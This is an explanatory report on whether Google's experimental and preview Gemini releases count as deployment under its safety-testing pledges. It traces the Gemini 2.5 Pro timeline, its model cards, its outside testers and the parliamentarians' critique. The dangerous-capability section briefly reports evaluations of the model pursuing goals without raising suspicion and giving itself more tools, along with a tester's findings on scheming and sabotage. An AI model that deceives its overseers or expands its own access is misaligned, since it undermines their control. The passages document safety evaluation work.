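# Whether preview and experimental AI model releases count as deployment under safety-testing pledges

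## Release stages and safety-testing pledges

AI companies have promised, in agreements with governments and in their own policies, to look for serious risks in their most capable models before deploying them. Google made such a pledge in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On 29 September 2026, it signed a further set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Deployment triggers many of the duties in such pledges, but companies usually release a model in stages rather than at a single moment, opening it to more and more people, and may wait months before declaring it finished.

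When a developer has promised to test its models before deploying them, a public release labeled "experimental" raises the question of whether that testing must already be done. The question became a practical one in 2025, when Google gave the experimental label as the reason Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already open to the public, had no safety report. If a model counts as deployed only once its developer drops the label, the developer decides when its own duties begin. If it counts as deployed from the first day of public access, the developer has to finish testing before it can collect the early feedback that experimental releases are meant to gather.

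### The stages of a Gemini release

Gemini is Google's main family of AI models. The public uses it through the Gemini app, developers through the Gemini API (an interface that lets a program send requests to the model), and many businesses through Google Cloud. Google defines its release stages in documentation for developers and cloud customers, who mostly want to know whether a service will keep working. The definitions cover billing, support and stability, but not safety testing.

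Google's own staff are the first users of its new models. They had used Gemini 4 Argon for some weeks before Google announced it on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). A Google manager told Mills that many of them relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems, so a model can be used for real work inside the company before any outsider has seen it.

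The next stage is release to selected outsiders, for which Google Cloud has two names. "Early access" is limited to invited testers, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google offers them no technical support and does not guarantee that it will release the product. An "alpha" is also usually by invitation and lasts about six months, during which Google checks that the product works and gathers feedback from a limited set of customers.

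Google has offered its cybersecurity models in a similar way without using either name. In July 2026 it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, with no published price, selection criteria or date for a general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Access limited to selected partners can still reach many users. Google says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that its Fairwind Program, which gives security teams access to a later model of this kind, has more than 650 partners. Partners must restrict access to employees in their cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, but five people at each partner would total more than 3,000 users.

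Three release stages are open to the public. Google defines them on its model page for developers. Google Cloud describes preview and general availability for its own customers, and Google's developer documentation of March 2025 describes experimental models more fully. A "rate limit" is a cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time.

| Stage | Who gets access | Price and limits | Terms and support | Can the model change? |
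|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | All users of the Gemini API (2025 wording) | Free in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro; tighter rate limits | Typically unsuitable for production use; no guarantee of a later stable version | Yes; Google may also withdraw access |
| Preview | Developers and cloud customers, often after a public announcement | Usually paid; rate limits may be tighter | Google Cloud promises no support or level of service; rules on production use vary | Yes, before it becomes stable; at least two weeks' notice of retirement |
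| General availability ("stable" in the developer documentation) | All customers | Paid, with a free tier for some models | Ready for production use; a service-level agreement where one applies | Usually not |

The experimental label has become rare. In Google's July 2026 model list, Lyria RealTime, a music generator, is the only product with that label, and the most capable Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a preview. The dispute over newer models is therefore mostly about previews, and it matters how much a preview differs from an experimental release.

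Google treats preview and experimental releases as similar. In March 2025 it described experimental models as "available in Preview, as defined in the Terms". At least one of its contracts, Google Cloud's *Cloud Identity Service Specific Terms*, puts "Preview" and "Experimental" in a single class of pre-general-availability offerings, along with early access, alpha and beta. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro into public preview, developers gained the option to pay for higher rate limits, while the experimental version stayed available for free with lower ones, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The public could use the model under either label.

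Google has loosened its rules on what customers may do with a preview. It generally says that previews on its cloud service belong in test environments unless it states otherwise. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* are stricter, allowing customers to use such products only for evaluation and testing and prohibiting commercial use and disclosure of the output to third parties. The November 2025 version of those terms had no list of exempt models. By the version of 22 April 2026, Google had exempted twelve, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for customers who reach them through its enterprise platform. The current list is longer and also covers paid previews in general. Google's developer page describes a preview model as one "which may be used for production". A business can thus sell a service built on Gemini 3.1 Pro while Google still calls the model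 a preview. Judging by the terms, it is hard to describe such a preview as just a test.

Price doesn't indicate a model's release stage either. In May 2026 Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with no free tier, charging $2 to $4 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that Google lists as stable, has a free tier. On Google's October 2026 price list, the preview and generally available versions of the video model Gemini Omni Flash cost the same.

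A preview does not always lead to general availability. Google Cloud says previews last about six months on average, but that figure does not show how many models never reach general availability. By July 2026 Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and its list of stable models included no Gemini 3 Pro model except an image generator. A duty that begins only at general availability would never have applied to a model with that history, however many people had used it.

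General availability mostly adds commitments from Google. The company supports the model for production use and, where a service-level agreement applies, promises a certain quality of service. Its formal policy on retiring products also starts at this stage, since Google Cloud excludes anything earlier. End users may not know which stage a model is in. Developers can request the "latest" version of a model instead of a named one, and Google then supplies the newest release, which can be stable, preview or experimental. Google emails developers two weeks before a switch, but doesn't email the people who use their apps.

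Google does not take every model through every stage. On 30 September 2026, it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and planned to widen access after additional testing, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Paying subscribers were the first consumers to get it, Oberoi reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026).

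### Three duties that can attach to deployment

A company can pledge to assess a model's risks itself, to let outsiders test the model, or to publish the results. It can do one of these on time and another late or not at all.

The internal assessment is the most elaborate. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company ran automated and human evaluations during and after training, and specialist teams did red teaming, in which they tried to get the model to break its safety policies. Evaluators from outside the development team ran separate "assurance" tests and kept the questions from the developers so they could not tune the model to pass. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council then decided whether to release the model.

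Google also tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and Google sets internal alert thresholds well below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels but crossed one alert threshold, for cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards.

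Models change between stages, so it also matters which version a company has assessed. The card covers an experimental version from March 2025 and a preview version from May. For the May version, Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for the other severe risks. The new version solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty cybersecurity challenges, compared with 11 for the old one, and both solved 4 of the 12 hard ones. Carrying results over seems reasonable when the differences are that small, but the company has to make that judgement again each time it changes versions.

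External testers do not answer to the company, and they sometimes cover areas it left out. For example, Google's internal experts did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its external testers did cover chemistry.

Two government bodies do much of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models for national security risks. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI and has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give it versions with weaker safety guardrails so testers can see what a model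 can do when it does not refuse. The two bodies sometimes examine the same model. For example, OpenAI gave both of them GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards.

Developers usually publish their safety results in a model card, also called a system card, which also describes the model and its limits. Google's cards for Gemini are meant to give "essential information" and may change as the company revises the model. For the Gemini 2.5 series, Google also planned to publish a longer technical report after general availability. A card need not include everything the company knows. For example, Google mentions in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that outsiders tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it reports only its internal results in that section.

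Whether a company met its safety-testing pledges can depend on which release counts as deployment. In a hypothetical case, a company completes its own risk assessment in February, opens an experimental version to the public on 1 March and gives a government institute access on 15 March. On 1 April it launches a paid preview and publishes a model card, and in June it declares general availability. If the experimental release was the deployment, the company assessed the risks on time but brought in outside testers two weeks late and published the model card a month late. It met all three duties if the deployment was the paid preview.

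### Why testing before release is different

A company that finds a safety problem before release can delay the launch, change the model or cancel it. Mills notes that OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security issues. If the company finds the same problem after release, it can add filters or switch the model off, because it runs the model on its own computers. But by then people have used the model, and some customers may have built products on it, so withdrawal is more disruptive and cannot undo any harm already done.

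Early access for outside testers also depends on governments. For part of 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It had dropped that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Google took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process with Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check at which stage companies were supposed to hand over their models.

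If testers get a model only after its experimental launch, they are examining something the public already uses, and they can influence only the next launch.

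## The Gemini 2.5 Pro release of 2025 and its safety documents

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model 22 days later. Twelve days after that, it published results from its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google updated the model at least twice before declaring it generally available in June.

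The release dates below come from Google's changelog for the Gemini API. Version names contain dates, so "03-25" is the version of 25 March.

| Date in 2025 | Days since first public access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Experimental release (version 03-25) |
| By 31 March | 6 or fewer | Access for all users of the Gemini app |
| 4 April | 10 | Paid preview (also 03-25) |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card |
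| 28 April | 34 | Longer card with dangerous-capability results |
| 6 May | 42 | New preview (version 05-06) |
| 9 May | 45 | Updated card, now covering 05-06 as well |
| 5 June | 72 | New preview (version 06-05) |
| 17 June | 84 | Stable version, meaning general availability |
| June | About 84 | Technical report |
| 26 June | 93 | Shutdown of the experimental version |

If the deadline is the paid preview instead of the experimental release, the first model card was 12 days late and the dangerous-capability results were 24 days late. If the deadline is general availability, the card was 62 days early and the results were 50 days early.

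### Who had access, and to which version

Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced the experimental version in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. He reported results in reasoning, mathematics, science and coding, but no safety results. Developers could use the model in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu also promised prices within weeks for commercial customers who needed higher limits for "scaled production use".

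Free users of the Gemini app got the model within days. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* includes the release to "all Gemini users". TIME put the number of users in the hundreds of millions and quoted a post in which Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that followed in June, puts the app's users at 400 million, though not all of them will have tried this model.

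Outsiders were soon building on the experimental version. On 28 March an independent developer, Joel Zhang, started a livestream in which the model played the video game Pokémon Blue. The model completed the game on 2 May, after 813 hours of play.

According to Simon Willison, a software developer, the paid preview of 4 April was the same model under a second name, offered on different terms. Customers on the lowest paid tier could send 150 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, and a tier above it had much higher limits. Google used data from the free tier to improve its products, but not data from paying customers. According to VentureBeat, no earlier experimental model from Google had come with billing and higher limits.

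On 6 May, Google released a new preview that was better at coding and at calling functions in other software. It also redirected requests that named the March preview to the new version. Google's own benchmark results for the new version were mixed. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. The model in the June technical report scored 88.0% on the same competition.

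The changelog entries for the 5 June preview and the 17 June stable version list the same new feature, "adaptive thinking", and no differences between the two versions, which may well be the same model. Google thus released at least three different versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in under three months.

### The first model card

Reporters were asking about the missing safety report by the start of April. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, Google said it had not published one because the model was labelled experimental. The report was still missing a week after the first statement, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

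The card appeared on 16 April. TIME counted eight pages, while Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six. The original has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last of which holds only the end of a paragraph and a six-item list. About two of those pages cover safety, and the rest cover the model's design, training data, hardware, intended uses and benchmark scores.

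Google reported five automated safety and tone scores in the card, all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. These included policy violation rates, which were 3.6% lower for text and 4.2% lower for images. Google also ran assurance tests, using staff outside the development team, but reported only "low violation rates" without giving figures. It named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the model's main safety limitations.

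The card had no results from the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google listed these tests among the evaluations it had carried out and said a separate report on them was "coming soon". The card did not mention outside testers.

The first card was a late report on the experimental model, which the public had been using since March, although the card's title refers only to the "Preview". Google had run the benchmarks on the experimental version, and in May it added a footnote explaining that the model it had called "Preview" in the first card was "Experimental (03-25)".

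OpenAI had a similar gap to Google's three weeks. It released Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, according to TIME.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the model card "meager". He wrote on X that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. The first explanation is harder to rule out than the second, which fits the dates poorly. Google had opened the model to everyone on the Gemini app in March, and it published the missing results less than two weeks after Bankston's comments, well before general availability.

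### The dangerous-capability results

On 28 April Google replaced the short card with a 17-page one. The 9 May version is also 17 pages long, and Google marked its main additions as updates, so most of the remaining text probably dates from April.

The results cover four areas. On weapons, Google used multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and asked experts to grade the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model scored higher than its predecessors, and the experts found some answers precise enough to be "potentially actionable". But it did not consistently get a user through the hardest steps in building a weapon.

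Google measured hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. The March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks because of its score on a newer set of challenges built around the skills needed for real attacks.

The third area was AI research. Google gave the model five engineering problems that each take a human specialist several hours. In the May card, Google recalculated the average score as 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution. The body of the same card lists the model's performance as "roughly 10-30%" of an expert's, and Google did not explain how the two figures relate.

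Google tested whether the model could deceive its overseers. The model solved 2 of 5 challenges that required it to pursue a goal without raising suspicion, and 2 of 11 that required it to understand and alter its own situation, for instance by giving itself access to more tools.

None of the documents gives the dates of these tests. In its statement of 2 April, Google named development and assurance evaluations as examples of its testing before release, but not the dangerous-capability tests. In the first card, it included them among evaluations held "prior to release", which could mean before 25 March or before the paid preview named in the card's title. The May card omits "prior to release" from the same passage, perhaps because it covered two versions by then.

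Google's method would have allowed it to release the model before running these tests. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach a critical level. Google wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach such a level, and its later tests found that it had not. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did cross the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and if Google ran that test after 25 March, the public had the model before Google knew it had crossed the threshold.

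Google published the 9 May model card three days after releasing the version it newly covered. Google reused most of the March results for severe risks, and the only assurance testing it reported for the new version was on child safety.

### The June technical report

The technical report is the longest of the documents, with about 20 pages on safety. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests for it and again found that the model had not reached a critical level. However, the model now solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in the newer hacking set, up from 4 for both the March and May versions. Google rates those hard challenges at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional and called the result "surprisingly high". The increase is a good reason not to treat the results for an early preview as results for the finished model.

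Some of the differences between the documents come from changes to the tests rather than the model. In the April card, the March version's violation rate for images was 4.2% lower than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. After Google revised its tests, the May card showed a reduction of only 0.8% for the same version. In the June report, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.8% higher than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google reviewed the violations by hand and found none of them egregious. Google warned that scores from the revised tests are not comparable with those in earlier cards, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the model became less safe between March and June.

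### What outside testers did, and when

Google first mentioned "third party external testers" in the 28 April card, without naming them. It had not answered Fortune's questions about whether it had submitted the model to UK AISI or to the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. UK AISI had received earlier generations of Gemini, according to Nolan and Kahn.

The technical report contains the fullest account of the outside testing. Google gave several independent groups access to version 05-06 through AI Studio for "a number of weeks" and paid them for their time. The groups could send prompts to the model and turn its safety filters down or off as far as AI Studio allowed ordinary users to, but they could not inspect its inner workings. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings, and Google published only a summary.

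According to that summary, one group tested the model for deception, scheming and sabotage. It found the model about as capable of scheming as other models it had evaluated, but not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Another group found the model markedly better at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A team of specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics posed as attackers and tried to plan an operation with the model's help. They got accurate information, but the steps were too general to help a malicious actor. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks reached a similar conclusion.

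Researchers also examined whether the model could help people damage democratic processes or radicalise others. Google had no equivalent tests of its own. It passed the findings to its internal teams but did not include them in the report.

Google acknowledged that the outside groups did not test the final version. They mainly tested 05-06, which was also not the version that the public had used for the first six weeks. Testing an early version lets the developer act on the findings before it finishes the model. In this case, though, a later version scored higher on the hard hacking challenges than the one the groups examined.

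Google's technical report does not make clear whether a government body tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It says that, for models with new capabilities or large improvements, Google brings in outside groups including "a government body", but it does not name the body or state that it tested this model. The section on outside testing mentions only civil society and commercial organisations, and Google left that section unchanged when it later revised the report. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which organised a protest against the company in June 2025, states that none of Google's reports had named the testers or disclosed whether governments took part. This is nearly right, apart from the technical report's general mention of a government body.

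In August 2025, TIME covered an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its pledges. Google told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, but only after the 25 March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. Apollo is known for testing whether AI models scheme against their developers, so it may have run the deception tests in the technical report, but Google has not linked any of the three to particular results there.

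Google's statement establishes that the public had the model before UK AISI did, but not how long before. If the institute received the model on 26 March, it could have reported problems before the paid preview or the first model card, but if it received the model in May, Google had already been selling it for a month. TIME's account also does not include which version the institute tested, how long it had or what it found.

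It is also unclear when the three companies had access. If they were among the groups in the technical report, they probably did much of their work between 6 May, when Google released version 05-06, and general availability six weeks later. But Google had mentioned outside testers in its card more than a week before 05-06 came out. The companies may have had 05-06 before the public did, or they may have tested the March version too. Google may also have been describing its usual practice, since the passage is in the present tense and gives no outside results. Google's answers to TIME, as published, do not mention the US AI Safety Institute.

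## Google's case that an experimental release is not a deployment, and the replies

Google defended its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro only in short statements to journalists and a few lines in its model cards, so readers have to infer some of its reasoning. The main statement came from Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, who told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April 2025 that the model lacked a safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said that Google had already run safety tests, and that such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a model card.

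### The argument in four premises

1. An experimental release is limited, and its purpose is to collect feedback. Doshi said this.
2. The duty to report on safety falls due at the production launch. This is partly inferred. Doshi said Google would publish its model card then, but TIME does not quote her as saying that any pledge set that date.
3. The model had already passed Google's internal safety tests. Doshi and a spokesperson both said that Google had run tests. That the model passed them is inferred from Google's decision to release it.
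4. An unfinished model will change, so full documentation should wait until it is finished. This is inferred from Doshi's remark that Google improves a model between the experimental release and the production launch.

The conclusion is also inferred. In the statements that TIME and Fortune published, nobody at Google said outright that an experimental release is not a deployment and that Google had therefore broken no promise by April. Doshi's words also fit a weaker conclusion, that Google had deployed the model but could publish the report later. The stronger conclusion would let a company that has promised to test before deployment open a model to the public without testing it, while the weaker one would still require the company to test first and would only give it more time to publish.

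### Whether the release was limited

Days before Doshi's interview, Google had opened the model to all free users of the Gemini app, whom TIME numbered in the hundreds of millions. By mid-April it was also making the model widely available to American college students, according to Kahn and Nolan. It is hard to call a release on that scale limited. Google Cloud already had an early access stage, restricted to invited testers, that fits Doshi's description better.

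Google could answer that it tightly limited each person's use of the experimental version, did not guarantee a stable successor, and could withdraw the version at any time. A wide release also has a safety benefit, since a few hundred invited testers are unlikely to encounter a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

These limits are real, but most of them protect customers from relying on a product that Google might withdraw. A rate limit does little to stop someone who needs only a few accurate answers about a weapon. A release meant to collect feedback can still be a deployment, because companies also collect feedback on finished products. Of the four premises, this one fits the facts of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release least well.

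### When the report falls due

Doshi's phrase "production launch" could refer to the paid preview, which began the day after the interview, or to general availability in June. Google published the first card after the paid preview began but well before general availability, so whether it met its own deadline depends on which one she meant.

Google's written plans were more complicated than Doshi's account. In the first model card, Google promised a technical report once per model family, after general availability, and reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". It did not tie the dangerous-capability reports to any release stage. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, wrote that Google, unlike its rivals, publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage.

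Critics can point out that Google published other results before the production launch. When it released the experimental version, it announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". If the model was finished enough for Google to measure and advertise its abilities, Google could have reported on its safety in the same post.

One reasonable answer is that developers need benchmark scores to decide what to try the model on, and those scores carry little risk. Safety results take longer to review because some details, such as those of a biological weapons test, could help an attacker. But this explains only some of the missing information. The five automated scores in the first card would not help an attacker. If Google had them in March, it could have published them with the benchmarks.

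### Tests that Google had already run

A day before Doshi's interview, a Google DeepMind spokesperson also said that the company had tested the model before release. Either Google had the results and was withholding them from people already using the model, or important results did not yet exist and the spokesperson's assurance was much weaker.

Kevin Bankston, the AI governance adviser who called the first card "meager", suspected that Google's tests were still unfinished in mid-April. He saw the card as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Earlier that month, he told Nolan and Kahn that companies were releasing models too quickly if they could not keep their most basic voluntary commitments. He wanted lawmakers to impose clear transparency requirements.

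Google's best reply is that testing and publishing are separate duties. A company can finish its tests, decide that a model is safe enough to release, and then spend a few weeks writing up the results. A short delay in publishing is therefore no evidence that the company skipped the tests.

This reply is good, and it makes part of Google's argument unnecessary. If Google had finished its risk assessment by 25 March, it had assessed the model before deployment even if the experimental release counts as deployment. Google would then need the "experimental" label only to excuse the late report. The label matters more if some tests came later. Google has not published the dates of its dangerous-capability tests, and in April outsiders could not check whether it had finished them before the release, because they had only Google's word that it had tested the model.

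Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker had rushed it to market and left safety for later. In August, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, similarly imagined a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. Both comparisons are a little unfair to Google, which said it had run tests before release. A closer parallel would be a carmaker that has tested the brakes but sells the car before publishing the results.

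### Documenting a model that will change

Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro before general availability, and a later version was better at hacking. A long report on the March version would have been out of date by June. This gives some support for delaying full documentation.

But a model card is easy to revise, and Google had updated its card twice by 9 May. It could have published a short card on 25 March and added to it later.

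Google could object that each new card takes time from the people who run the tests. A deadline on release day might lead them to rush, or to spend time on paperwork instead of safeguards. Frequent updates can also confuse readers, especially if the company changes its tests between them. These are good reasons to keep the first card short, but they do not explain why there was no card.

If a model changes after people start using it and the company documents only the finished version, the company may never report on the version they used first. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Kahn and Nolan that Google planned to release a more complete report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might mean Google would publish no separate results for versions it had fine-tuned (trained further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity). Such versions can behave very differently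 from the model they are based on.

Even if all four premises were true, they would mainly show that a company may have good reasons to publish a report late. To conclude that the release was not a deployment, Google would also need to show that "deployment" excludes public releases of unfinished models.

### The lawmakers' letter

British parliamentarians challenged Google's reading of "deployment" in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, on 29 August 2025. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their own members of parliament for signatures. TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 on its web page, perhaps because some signed later. The signatories come from more than ten parties and include members of both houses of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh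 and Northern Irish legislatures. One is Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

The signatories wrote that Google could not escape its safety obligations by calling a public model "experimental". In their view, once anyone on the internet can use a frontier AI system, the company has deployed it "in every meaningful sense". They made three requests:

1. Google should define deployment in line with common understanding: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".
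2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should state which government agencies and independent organisations are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

The proposed definition depends on whether the public can use a model, which outsiders can check more easily than whether the company considers it finished. It also prevents a company from postponing its duties by keeping the "experimental" label for longer.

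The definition makes public access sufficient for deployment, but the signatories did not say whether access for a few hundred selected businesses, or use by a company's own staff, would also count. The letter's second request is for a timeline, so Google could satisfy it by promising to publish every safety report within, say, 30 days of public access. The letter does not require a report on the day of release. The signatories exaggerated slightly when they wrote that the first model card appeared "a month later", as Google took 22 days.

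PauseAI's background document *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argued that Google had violated only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, by publishing late and leaving outside testers out of the first card. It called Google's failure to say whether governments were involved in testing, even when reporters asked, an explicit violation. This second accusation does not depend on when the model was deployed. It was stronger in April, when Google did not answer Fortune's questions, than after Google told TIME in August that it had shared the model with UK AISI.

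In an online discussion, one critic of the letter who cares about AI safety argued that Google might not have broken its reporting pledge, because a promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities does not include a date. The critic also thought that Google was no worse than third among companies at publishing such results, far ahead of Meta and xAI, and that AI used internally by companies posed the greater danger. After others pointed out that UK AISI had received access late, the critic accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments on Gemini 2.5, but still preferred a deadline of a month after release to one on release day.

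Defenders of the letter replied that people would naturally take a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that Google could have said when it signed that it wanted two months. One of them added that the late report mattered mostly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

Other companies seem to have done worse. When the letter came out, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card. OpenAI justified not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 by arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Google's argument depends on the type of release rather than the type of model, but both companies decided for themselves whether their models were covered.

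Whether Google kept its own promise does not depend on what xAI or Meta did, though a comparison with them may affect how harshly Google deserves criticism. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was close by (Google DeepMind is headquartered in London). He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work and that governments should replace them with regulation.

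### Google's defence in August

The parts of Google's reply to the letter that journalists published did not mention the experimental label. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul commitments. The spokesperson also said that Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported the same statement and wrote that Google stood by its testing and reporting processes.

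Google explained in April why a report was not yet due, and said in August that it was keeping its promises. Both defences can be true, but the two ways of reconciling them have different consequences for later models.

One reading treats general availability in June as the deployment. On this reading, the model cards came out before deployment and the technical report at about the same time. UK AISI's access would also have come before deployment if it fell before 17 June, but Google has said only that it came after the March release. This reading explains why the spokesperson could describe outside tests as part of development when the public already had the model. It also means that Google could release its next model as an experiment months before a report was due.

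The other defence is to accept that Google deployed the model in March but argue that it still kept its promises, because it ran internal tests first and later brought in outside testers and published its results. This works only if the pledges are flexible about outside testing and publication dates. It also makes Doshi's explanation unnecessary, because if the pledges set no deadline for the report, it was not late, whether or not the model was called experimental. On this reading, Google would still have to finish its internal risk assessment before opening its next model to the public, even as an experiment.

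The August statement fits both readings, so outsiders cannot tell which one Google accepts or what it believes it owes them when it releases a preview. The signatories' first request was for a definition, which would have settled this.

### Deployment in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google has written more carefully about deployment in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt this kind of policy, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework has had four versions, and version 3.1 was still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026.

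Google's main rule on releases applies to models that have reached a critical capability level. For these models, Google prepares a "safety case", an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body reviews it. The table compares the releases that had to wait for this review.

| Version | Releases that had to wait for a review | Use by Google's own staff |
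|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Deployment", with no definition; safety cases only at one of several levels of safeguards | Monitoring of large-scale internal deployments at that same level |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | General availability | No review required |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | All external deployments | Review of large-scale internal deployments, for models that could greatly speed up AI research |
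| 3.1 (April 2026) | All external deployments, now with a definition | Review of high-risk internal deployments, for AI research and misalignment risks |

Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* four days before the Seoul commitments, so the document is the best guide to how the company used the word "deployment" when it signed them. Google did not limit the word to production use or general availability, and even applied it to use by its own employees when it proposed to monitor "large-scale internal deployments". This broad usage makes it harder to argue that Google understood the Seoul commitments to cover only finished products.

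Version 1.0 based its schedule for dangerous-capability tests on a model's development. Google aimed to test each time "effective compute", a measure that combines a model's size, training data and computing power with improvements in method, had grown sixfold. It also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning.

General availability entered the policy nine months later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which applied when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, allowed a "general availability deployment" only after an internal body had found the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has the same rule, so the wording was deliberate. Read literally, the rule allowed Google to release a model with a critical capability to the public as an experiment before anyone had approved its safety case. Google could still have held back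 such a model under other parts of the policy, but it had not promised to.

Version 2.0 somewhat supports the idea that Google's duties begin at general availability. But the rule never applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached no critical level, and it required an internal review instead of a public report. Google also did not tie testing to a release, writing only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

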